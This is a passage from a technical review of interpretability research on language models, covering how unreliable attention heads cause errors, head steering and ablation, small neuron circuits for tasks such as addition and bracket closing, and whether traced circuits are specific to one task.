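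## Whether unreliable components cause errors, 2024 to 2026

A model can be accurate even if most of its components often promote wrong tokens, because their errors may cancel in the sum. Noisy promotion alone therefore doesn't explain why models make mistakes. Rai and colleagues propose that mistakes happen when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. To test this, researchers have to make some components stronger or weaker and see whether the answers change.

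### Recalled facts against copied text

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a conflict between memory and copying in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple", and it favoured the copied answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

Several late heads promoted the copied answer. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, made up about 70% of the heads' total contribution in the opposite direction. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than raising that of "Apple". Multiplying these two heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. Ablating both heads lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening three heads in the same way raised the share from 30% to 50%.

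A few heads can therefore decide an answer without being reliable sources of facts. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the same two heads then reduced GPT-2's share of factual answers to below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. The heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied text is true.

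In 62% of the original GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the factual answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" does. With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the factual answer on 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. Some heads in Pythia-6.9B have opposite effects on different prompts. For example, L24H5 favours the copied answer when the answer is a place and the recalled answer when it is a language, so its average effect is close to zero.

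The effect also varies with the model and the wording. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) could only raise the share of factual answers from 15% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2 Small, they got 49.8% factual answers without changing any heads, by turning the prompt's second sentence into a question, compared with 5% on a similar set of prompts in the original form.

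Whether a head is "reliable" therefore depends on the prompts. Here even the right answer is debatable, because the prompt asks for a redefinition. Brackets are a clearer test because only one answer is correct.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, had already found that some attention heads and whole feed-forward layers do well on classification tasks that the full model does badly. Others do much worse than chance or always give the same label. The researchers learned a weight for each head and layer from 24 labelled examples. Across eight tasks, this made Llama-2-7B 6.0 percentage points more accurate on average than putting the same 24 examples in the prompt.

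RASteer, Rai and colleagues' method for brackets, is simpler. It ranks components by the number of sub-tasks on which they are accurate, breaking ties by average F1. It then multiplies the outputs of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, which the researchers chose for each model on separate prompts. RASteer strengthens the same components on every prompt and at every token position, because in normal use nobody knows in advance how many brackets a line will need.

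GPT-2 XL originally got every three-bracket and four-bracket prompt wrong. Strengthening its top ten heads raised its accuracy on both to about 100%, and five heads were enough for the three-bracket prompts. With 60 heads strengthened, all seven models reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets.

Many of these heads are unreliable by the method's standard. Only four heads in GPT-2 XL were accurate on more than one sub-task, so six of its top ten were accurate on just one. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each had only 12 heads accurate on any sub-task, so 48 of the top 60 in each model were accurate on none.

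Strengthening a few heads can correct a wrong answer. Suppose ten heads together give the right token a lead of 3 over its closest rival, and the rest of the model gives the rival a lead of 4. The rival therefore leads by 1. Multiplying the ten heads' outputs by 1.5 raises their contribution to 4.5, so the right token now leads by 0.5, if nothing else changes.

The rival's lead of 4 could come from heads that misjudge the number of brackets or from a general preference for common tokens, and the calculation would be the same. RASteer's success is therefore good evidence that the helpful heads were too weak, but weaker evidence that unreliable heads caused the errors. Rai and colleagues strengthened the helpful heads but didn't try weakening the unreliable ones, which would have been a more direct test of whether they caused errors.

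They also checked whether strengthening the top 20 heads harmed programming in general, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

Strengthening the heads did little harm, although CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points with up to 60 heads strengthened. Llama 2's gain may come from handling brackets better or from something else these heads do.

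### Where strengthening did not help

Strengthening neurons had little effect. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening 60 neurons made no difference on three-bracket prompts. Rai and colleagues suggest this is because a neuron's fixed ranking limits it to two sub-tasks, and because neurons may need to act together. The comparison with attention heads is also uneven, since 60 neurons are about 0.02% of the model's neurons, while five heads are 0.4% of its heads.

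GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate on four-bracket prompts, and the F1 scores of their top 60 heads look alike. Yet steering improved only GPT-2 Medium, so having such heads is not enough to make steering work. The researchers leave the cause of the difference open. Accuracy and F1 don't measure the size of a head's contribution, so the models may differ in how much their better heads add.

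The researchers then tried RASteer on arithmetic, strengthening the 30 heads with the highest recall.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

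Pythia improved a good deal on multiplication and division, but GPT-2 XL did not improve on three of the four operations. If a model fails because other components outweigh its good ones, strengthening the good ones should help. GPT-2 XL may have no heads that help it add, or the ranking may have missed them. The claim that errors come from interference fits the bracket results much better than the arithmetic results.

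### Reliable heads and important heads

For comparison, Rai and colleagues ranked heads by their importance in activation patching and strengthened the top ones. In models with over a billion parameters, this worked about as well as RASteer. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, it failed on four-bracket prompts even with 60 heads, and strengthening more heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

The comparison puts patching at a disadvantage. Patching needs prompts that the model gets right, so its rankings for the GPT-2 models came only from easier sub-tasks, whereas RASteer used labelled four-bracket prompts. But this disadvantage can't fully explain the results, because the patching ranking worked for GPT-2 XL, which got no three- or four-bracket prompts right.

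The two methods often chose different heads. In CodeLlama, each method had to select five heads before accuracy on four brackets reached about 100%, but strengthening only the three heads they shared was enough. The shared heads were also enough in Llama 2, where accuracy had started at 1%. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening the one shared head had no effect, but strengthening either method's four unshared heads brought accuracy to about 100%.

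Rai and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy. It does show that no single head is essential to the correction. But Pythia already got 83% of these prompts right, so the gap to close was small. Suppose the right token trails by 0.5 on the remaining prompts, and each of the nine heads adds 0.3 in its favour. Doubling one head's output is not enough, but doubling any four adds 1.2. Simple addition can therefore produce the whole result, even if the model normally uses all nine heads. Researchers would have to ablate each set in turn to find out whether one can replace the other.

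The result for GPT-2 Medium is harder to reconcile with simple addition. Strengthening its top ten RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy on four brackets. (Elsewhere the paper says this model needed more than ten.) When the researchers also strengthened five heads that patching had found important at earlier token positions, accuracy fell to 4%. With ten such heads, it fell almost to zero.

A head's output at an earlier position can affect the logits at the last position only through later components. If each component's contribution stayed the same when others changed, strengthening the five heads would have had no effect. The components' original contributions alone are therefore not enough to predict the effect of a large change. The drop also shows that strengthening a useful head can do harm, perhaps because later heads receive signals outside their normal range.

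RASteer strengthens heads at every position, so some of its benefit may come through later components. Its success therefore doesn't confirm that the contributions are independent.

### Heads that disrupt multi-step reasoning

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead removed heads that seemed to cause errors. They studied problems that need more steps than models usually handle, such as multiplying long numbers or tracking a state through 50 actions. Errors clustered at a few kinds of step. In the 50-action task, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name.

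At these points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers set each of the 784 heads to zero in turn. Removing any one of four heads, three of them in the first layer, raised the correct token's probability by about 0.6 on average. They chose these heads because they had the largest effects, which could exaggerate the benefit. But removing such heads also corrected errors on fresh samples from two tasks and left most correct answers unchanged.

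The heads that most affected correct predictions were almost entirely different from those that most affected wrong ones, apart from some basic heads that both depended on. But of the top ten late heads that write the answer, six were the same for both. In two of these heads, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.47 and the right one 4.33, which resembles noisy promotion.

This supports the idea that a faulty computation in a model can outweigh a sound one. But in this case the fault begins well before the heads that write the answer. Strengthening those late heads, as RASteer does, might not help, because doubling an output that favours the wrong token also doubles that token's lead.

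Li and colleagues used the finding to correct answers as a model writes them. When the model is uncertain about a token, a small second model picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method removes each of the three separately and takes a majority vote of the results. The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks, including results for a version of the method in which the researchers supplied the exact locations of the errors.

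| Model | Unaided | With correction | With errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Picking heads from the list at random worked less well on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Llama 3 still got every long multiplication wrong even when the method was given the locations of the errors, so some failures probably reflect a missing ability. Because the method removes heads only at uncertain tokens, the gains don't show that the models would perform better without those heads altogether.

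Other evidence suggests that few heads are always harmful. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, gave every head in four Llama 3 models a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They adjusted all the gates together to make correct text more likely, while slightly favouring open gates. A head whose gate closed anyway counted as interfering. Across three kinds of task, at most 1.3% of heads interfered in all ten runs, but 13.8% to 59.2% did so in at least one. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a head interferes seems to depend on which other heads are active.

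*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes attempts to improve reasoning by pushing heads' outputs in directions associated with correct answers. In one version, steering 22 heads improved three outcomes and worsened seven on 256 test problems. Steering gave no consistent benefit, whether the heads were selected or random. This null result also contrasts with *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, but the two findings are compatible because this intervention adds to a head's output instead of removing it.

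### What successful steering can show

Wang and Veitch (2025) conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that successful editing provides little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located. Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that the steered components are responsible for a behaviour. Wang and Veitch tested this reasoning on 16 heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B. With a simple edit, these heads improved the model's answers far more than random sets of 16 did. But when they trained the edits to work as well as possible, random sets often did just as well, as did five of 24 single heads picked at random.

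RASteer can only amplify what a head already writes, so it is less likely than a trained edit to work on random heads. Campregher and colleagues found that moderately strengthening random heads in GPT-2 rarely changed its answers, but Rai and colleagues report no random-head control for brackets.

RASteer's success shows that the combined outputs of the chosen heads push the model towards the right answer on the test prompts. But those prompts differ from the ranking prompts only in the number they contain, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effectiveness.

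Even then, the heads may not distinguish between kinds of line. In the invented example below, the model already responds differently to each kind of line but is biased towards shorter tokens. The arrows show what happens if steering adds 1 to the logit of ")))" and 2 to the logit of "))))" on every line.

| Brackets needed | ")" | "))" | ")))" | "))))" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 7 | 5 → 6 | 3 → 5 |
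| Two | 7 | 10 | 6 → 7 | 3 → 5 |
| Three | 5 | 9 | 8.5 → 9.5 | 6 → 8 |
| Four | 3 | 9 | 8.5 → 9.5 | 8 → 10 |

Before steering, the model chooses "))" on three-bracket and four-bracket lines. Afterwards, it gets all four kinds of line right, although the steering is the same on every line. Heads that always favour longer tokens could contribute to this improvement, and the many GPT-2 XL heads that were accurate only on four-bracket prompts may do this. Adding a constant to each bracket token's logit, without changing any head, would show how much of RASteer's gain depends on heads that tell the lines apart.

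That control would still test only what the heads promote, not whether they are specialised in the causal sense.

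## Small groups of neurons that carry a computation, 2026

Rai and colleagues scored neurons one at a time and found none that promoted the right bracket tokens with high precision. By then, most researchers who traced circuits had stopped using neurons because they expected superposition to spread each feature over many of them. They built circuits from attention heads, whole layers or SAE features instead. Researchers began using neurons again in 2026, when several studies found that very small groups of them can carry a computation.

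### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons had looked like poor units partly because earlier studies compared SAE features with the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output. Arora and colleagues point out that each of these coordinates mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. They used the hidden activations instead, and tested both choices on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

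They judged a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness, a ratio like the one in the bracket study, and by its completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average amount by which the right verb form's logit exceeds the wrong one's. The researchers measure $m(M)$ in the intact model, $m(\overline{C})$ with the circuit's units held at their average activations, and $m(\varnothing)$ with all units held at theirs. The formula for faithfulness replaces $m(\overline{C})$ with the value of $m$ when only the units outside the circuit are held at their averages.

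A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good despite the name. Suppose the lead is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every unit ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit working, and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Completeness can reveal backup. If either of two separate groups could do the whole job, each would score 1 on both measures.

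The circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the activations' privileged basis. A neuron's output vector usually has non-zero entries in nearly all of the layer's 4,096 output coordinates. Suppose one neuron encodes that the subject is plural, its output vector is spread evenly across the coordinates, and later layers read the signal along that vector's direction. A circuit of hidden activations can keep the whole signal with that one neuron, while a circuit of 41 output coordinates would keep only 1% of it.

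Patching every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so studies usually estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. One common method averages the gradient over several steps, using the same kind of integral as Dai and colleagues' score for knowledge neurons. To rank neurons, Arora and colleagues replaced this method with relevance patching, which takes a single backward pass. Relevance patching multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by a gradient that treats the network's non-linear steps as linear.

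An ordinary gradient can mislead at these steps. Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, a value between 0 and 1. At $z = -1.28$, SiLU's output is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit. Relevance patching freezes $\sigma(z)$ at its actual value of 0.22 and credits the input with the full −0.28. It also freezes the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation. Where two varying numbers are multiplied, it halves the gradient, because otherwise each would get full credit for their product.

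With this ranking, about 200 of the model's 459,000 or so neurons, roughly one in 2,300, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of different neurons may be lower, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

However, the task is narrow. The sentences follow four templates, the score compares only two forms of one verb, and the average activations preserve whatever the sentences have in common. A circuit with few neurons can also have many connections. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections for faithfulness above 80%.

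They also traced how a chat-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions, picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening, weakening or reversing the group's activations changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels.

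Some neurons fit their labels less well. According to their automatic descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un". But changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their readable descriptions, so they are a poor guide to the other 234.

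### Neurons in disguise

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use transcoders because they expect the features to be cleaner than neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of these features closely match individual neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

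Across 13 published transcoders, neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but about half of all feature activations in late layers. In Google's Gemma models, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9% at one billion parameters to 82.8% at 27 billion. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. In one dictionary of 32,000 features, about 94% of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in a transcoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 9% of the other features. Those other features can still be useful because they capture details that single neurons miss. The researchers found a transcoder feature that activated most strongly on the phrase itself for 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, but found such a neuron for close to none of them.

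The comparison also helps explain why neurons can look selective in one study and unselective in another. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Across the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. The text that activated a neuron feature was typically a subset, about a third, of the text that activated its neuron. Measured against the feature, the neuron therefore has a recall near 1 but a precision of about 0.34.

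A higher cut-off would remove most of those false positives. In at least 97.7% of comparisons for the median neuron feature, the matching neuron was more active on a token where the feature was active than on one where it wasn't. The neuron therefore carries nearly the same information as the feature, but its weaker activations make it look much less selective.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

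Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and later converts 14 into "February". When they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14.

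To find this part of the stream, they searched for a small set of directions, at most 16 out of 4,096, along which swapping the contents of two prompts would change the answer as expected. They then selected neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors had over 40% of their length within those directions, compared with about 6% for a random vector. For addition, 28 neurons met this threshold, or 0.2% of the layer.

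Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the layer's other 14,308 neurons to zero cut it only to 86%, and most of the new errors came from adding two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons that help add large numbers.

Nikankin and colleagues needed far more neurons than Feucht and colleagues for addition in a closely related model, about 200 in each of 16 layers. But they reduced all 16 layers at once, whereas Feucht and colleagues reduced only one.

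Each neuron in the group is active at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so no single neuron identifies a sum. Gould and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia-1.4B.

Different intervals can together single out a number, as Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics can. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, only 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 20 and 22 when divided by 50. The next number that does both is 122, which is 100 higher. As the example suggests, when the researchers copied a sum from a months question into an addition prompt, the probability rose for both the correct sum and that sum plus 100.

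Even the remainders come from several neurons working together. Feucht and colleagues represent the possible remainders for each interval as points on a circle. Each neuron pushes along a fixed line, and together the neurons with that interval push towards the correct remainder.

Two of the neurons separate odd sums from even ones. When the researchers ablated only these two, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers on either side. A neuron that favours every even number doesn't identify the exact sum, but when the sum is even, it can rule out the odd numbers next to it.

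Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* calls the group an "addition module". The group performs an operation that several tasks share. Of the 28 neurons, 16 also passed the threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours of the day. When the model got questions about months wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the tests, which means many of these errors arise after the addition.

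### A search that doesn't start from a task

Feucht and colleagues chose a task and then looked for its neurons. Shilov and colleagues reversed the order. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and scored each neuron at the last token by

$$\left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

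Next, Shilov and colleagues linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict. If two neurons are each among the top five on 1% of prompts, they should coincide by chance on about 1,000 of the ten million prompts. To link them, the researchers required a count eight standard deviations above expectation, or about 1,250 in this example. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the network into densely linked groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six resolutions, since finer settings find smaller groups, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

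Neurons that appear together may not compute anything together, so the researchers tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They measured each intervention by the KL divergence between the model's original probabilities $p$ and its new ones $q$, which is $\sum p \ln(p/q)$. If the model was originally certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability fell to 0.82, and 0.7 means it fell to about 0.5. A group had to pass all three tests within the same set of layers.

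| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | The group | At least 0.7 |
| The layers are necessary | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Without the test of the layers, a group of neurons could pass the sufficiency test trivially, because any group would pass in a layer whose neurons make no difference to the prediction.

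### Six neurons for "an"

The researchers examined one group in detail, the six neurons that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gave a median of 0.053.

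Removing every neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones gave 3.15, which is less damage than removing only the six always-on neurons. Some of the other neurons may therefore push the model towards the wrong words when those six are missing. In one example, removing the six changed the model's top choice after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts to see how the computation is divided among them. They removed the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones.

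| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The researchers call this "redundant voting". The neuron in layer 14 has by far the strongest effect on its own, but the other five can replace it almost completely. Its importance therefore depends on which other neurons are present.

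Simple addition could account for much of the redundancy. Suppose that, without the six neurons, words beginning with a vowel have a combined probability of about 1% (log-odds of −4.5), and that each neuron adds 2 to the log-odds. With all six, the log-odds are 7.5 and the probability is 99.9%. Removing one neuron lowers the probability only to 99.6%, but removing four lowers it to 38%. The other neurons don't have to compensate when one is removed, because the six together add more than is needed for a high probability.

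The community that contains these six neurons passed all three tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This precision is for the community as a whole. A single member may still be active on other text, or contribute to other predictions for which the community fails the tests.

Not all groups are redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

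### Closing brackets and holding back wrong words

One of the larger groups consists of 32 neurons that help the model close brackets. After "class Solution(object", the model gives a probability of 0.96 to "):", a single token for a closing bracket and a colon. With the group removed, it gives 0.92 to ":", so it still predicts the colon but leaves out the closing bracket.

All 32 neurons are in the first nine of the model's 32 layers. Neurons that early affect the output mostly through later components, so Rai and colleagues' method, which measures direct effects on the logits, could easily miss them. But this example concerns whether to close a bracket at all, so it doesn't show that the group can count brackets or avoid noisy promotion when the options are ")))" and "))))".

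Other groups reduce noise by suppressing a wrong token. Two neurons in layer 29 lower the probability of words such as "fractions". After "we could conceivably give", removing them raises the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. An OpenAI model that sorted 5,281 groups by function put 19.5% of them in this category. Some of its labels may be wrong, but the pattern suggests that parts of the studied model often promote certain words too strongly and that a few neurons correct for this. A count of promotions would miss these neurons, because they help by lowering a logit.

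Common phrases, such as "each other", were the largest category, at 42.3% of communities. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained. Retrieval and computation together accounted for 3.7% of communities and 2.9% of those prompts, so most communities have fairly simple functions.

### How much the groups explain

The communities passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when one community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve layers. Groups of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

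A group that passes in one layer accounts for what that layer's neurons contribute to the prediction. The attention heads and the neurons in the other layers still work normally, so even for these prompts, the group may explain only a small part of how the model reaches its answer.

Chance also accounts for some of the coverage. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some shuffled groups may have passed because they contained one neuron that was important enough on its own. The gap of seven percentage points is therefore better evidence that the neurons belong together than the total coverage is.

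The other 90% of prompts don't all depend on widely distributed computation. A prompt can fail because no tested set of layers matters enough to reach a divergence of 0.7, or because the search missed the right neurons. The scoring method ranked only 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons among the top 40 in their layer. The search also examined only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss groups that work across several positions.

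### Specific groups with unspecific members

The low precision of single neurons in the bracket study need not conflict with these results because, as superposition predicts, unselective neurons can be precise in combination. A larger group can also still work after losing some of its members. In an invented example, each of six neurons is active on every prompt ending in "an" and, at random, on 2% of other prompts. If 0.2% of all prompts end in "an", each neuron has a precision of only 0.09. A later component that responds when at least four of the six are active has a precision of 0.999, and it still detects every prompt ending in "an" if any two of the neurons are removed.

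As in the earlier voting example, this depends on the neurons making mistakes on different prompts. Precision scores for single components don't measure how much the components' errors overlap, so they can't predict the precision of a group.

A prediction can also depend on few neurons when each neuron serves several functions. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But the neurons that remained active could differ between inputs, so a neuron that was unnecessary on one prompt might be essential on another.

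Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's interactions with the rest of the network into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. A model given a written description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject.

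These results may not apply to Llama, which uses all its neurons for every token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and that the difference grew as the models used fewer of their experts at a time.

Larger groups have to share more neurons. With 459,000 neurons, Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 2,300 circuits of 200 neurons without any overlap. If it needed 10,000 such circuits, the average neuron would belong to more than four. Many of Shilov and colleagues' communities have fewer than ten neurons, and the model has room for about 46,000 separate groups of ten. Their search can't determine how much the groups overlap, because at each resolution it assigns every neuron to only one group.

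## Whether circuits belong to one task, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can trace a circuit for each of several tasks and measure how much the circuits overlap. Overlap can mean that the model solves two tasks in the same way, or that both tasks use units the model needs for almost everything it does.

### A shared algorithm for two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, and argued that the model uses a shared algorithm for both. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "Matthew and Robert went out, and Robert gave a ring to" and should continue with the name that appeared only once. In Colored Objects, it reads a list of three objects with their colours and must give the colour of one of them.

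The researchers traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a head's effect along one route, such as directly to the logits. On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt to the output. On IOI, three "inhibition" heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. On Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads supply the movers with information about which object the question concerns. The IOI circuit also includes a negative mover, a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

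Together, the two circuits contain 32 different heads, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. Two sets of the same sizes, picked at random from the model's heads, would share about two heads.

GPT-2 Medium always answered the Colored Objects questions with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

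The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so this repair isn't practical. Intervening on the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, as one might expect from a head that makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. This result is more informative because these heads worked mainly through the movers, which then attended less to the wrong colours. The inhibition heads can therefore do the same job on a task where the model normally gets little use from them.

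Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, cite similar findings, including one by Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) that similar operations on strings of text have overlapping circuits, which can be combined to represent more complex operations. But Li and Subramani object that these studies don't distinguish a shared algorithm from units that every task needs. As a contrast, Merullo and colleagues mention a published circuit for a greater-than task in GPT-2 Small that shares essentially no heads with that model's IOI circuit. The two tasks that Merullo and colleagues studied themselves both require the model to copy one of several candidates from the prompt.

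### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They traced circuits of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (all the neurons in a layer), and separately traced circuits of single neurons. They scored the units with relevance patching and EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps.

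For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the example's circuit $C_i$ was the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit $S$ was every unit that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse measures how much of a typical example's circuit the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If an example's circuit has 70 units and 56 of them are in the task's circuit, the reuse for that example is 0.8.

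To measure task specificity, the researchers set each task's circuit to zero and tested the model on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after the removal of task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose removing a model's addition circuit lowers its accuracy on addition from 95% to 25%, a drop of 70 points. If removing each of the other five circuits instead lowers it by 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 points, the average drop is also 70. The gap between the two is then 0, and the "addition circuit" has no special connection with addition. If the other drops are 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30 points, their average is 15 and the gap is 55.

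| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were therefore consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced each unit's activation with its average instead of zero.

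IOI and addition were exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI. Addition had some heads and blocks of its own. To test this, the researchers used stricter circuits, made up of units that appeared in every example. For each pair of tasks, they removed the heads and blocks that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this did at least as much harm to other tasks as to the task itself. For addition, it removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

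### Why neuron circuits vary between examples

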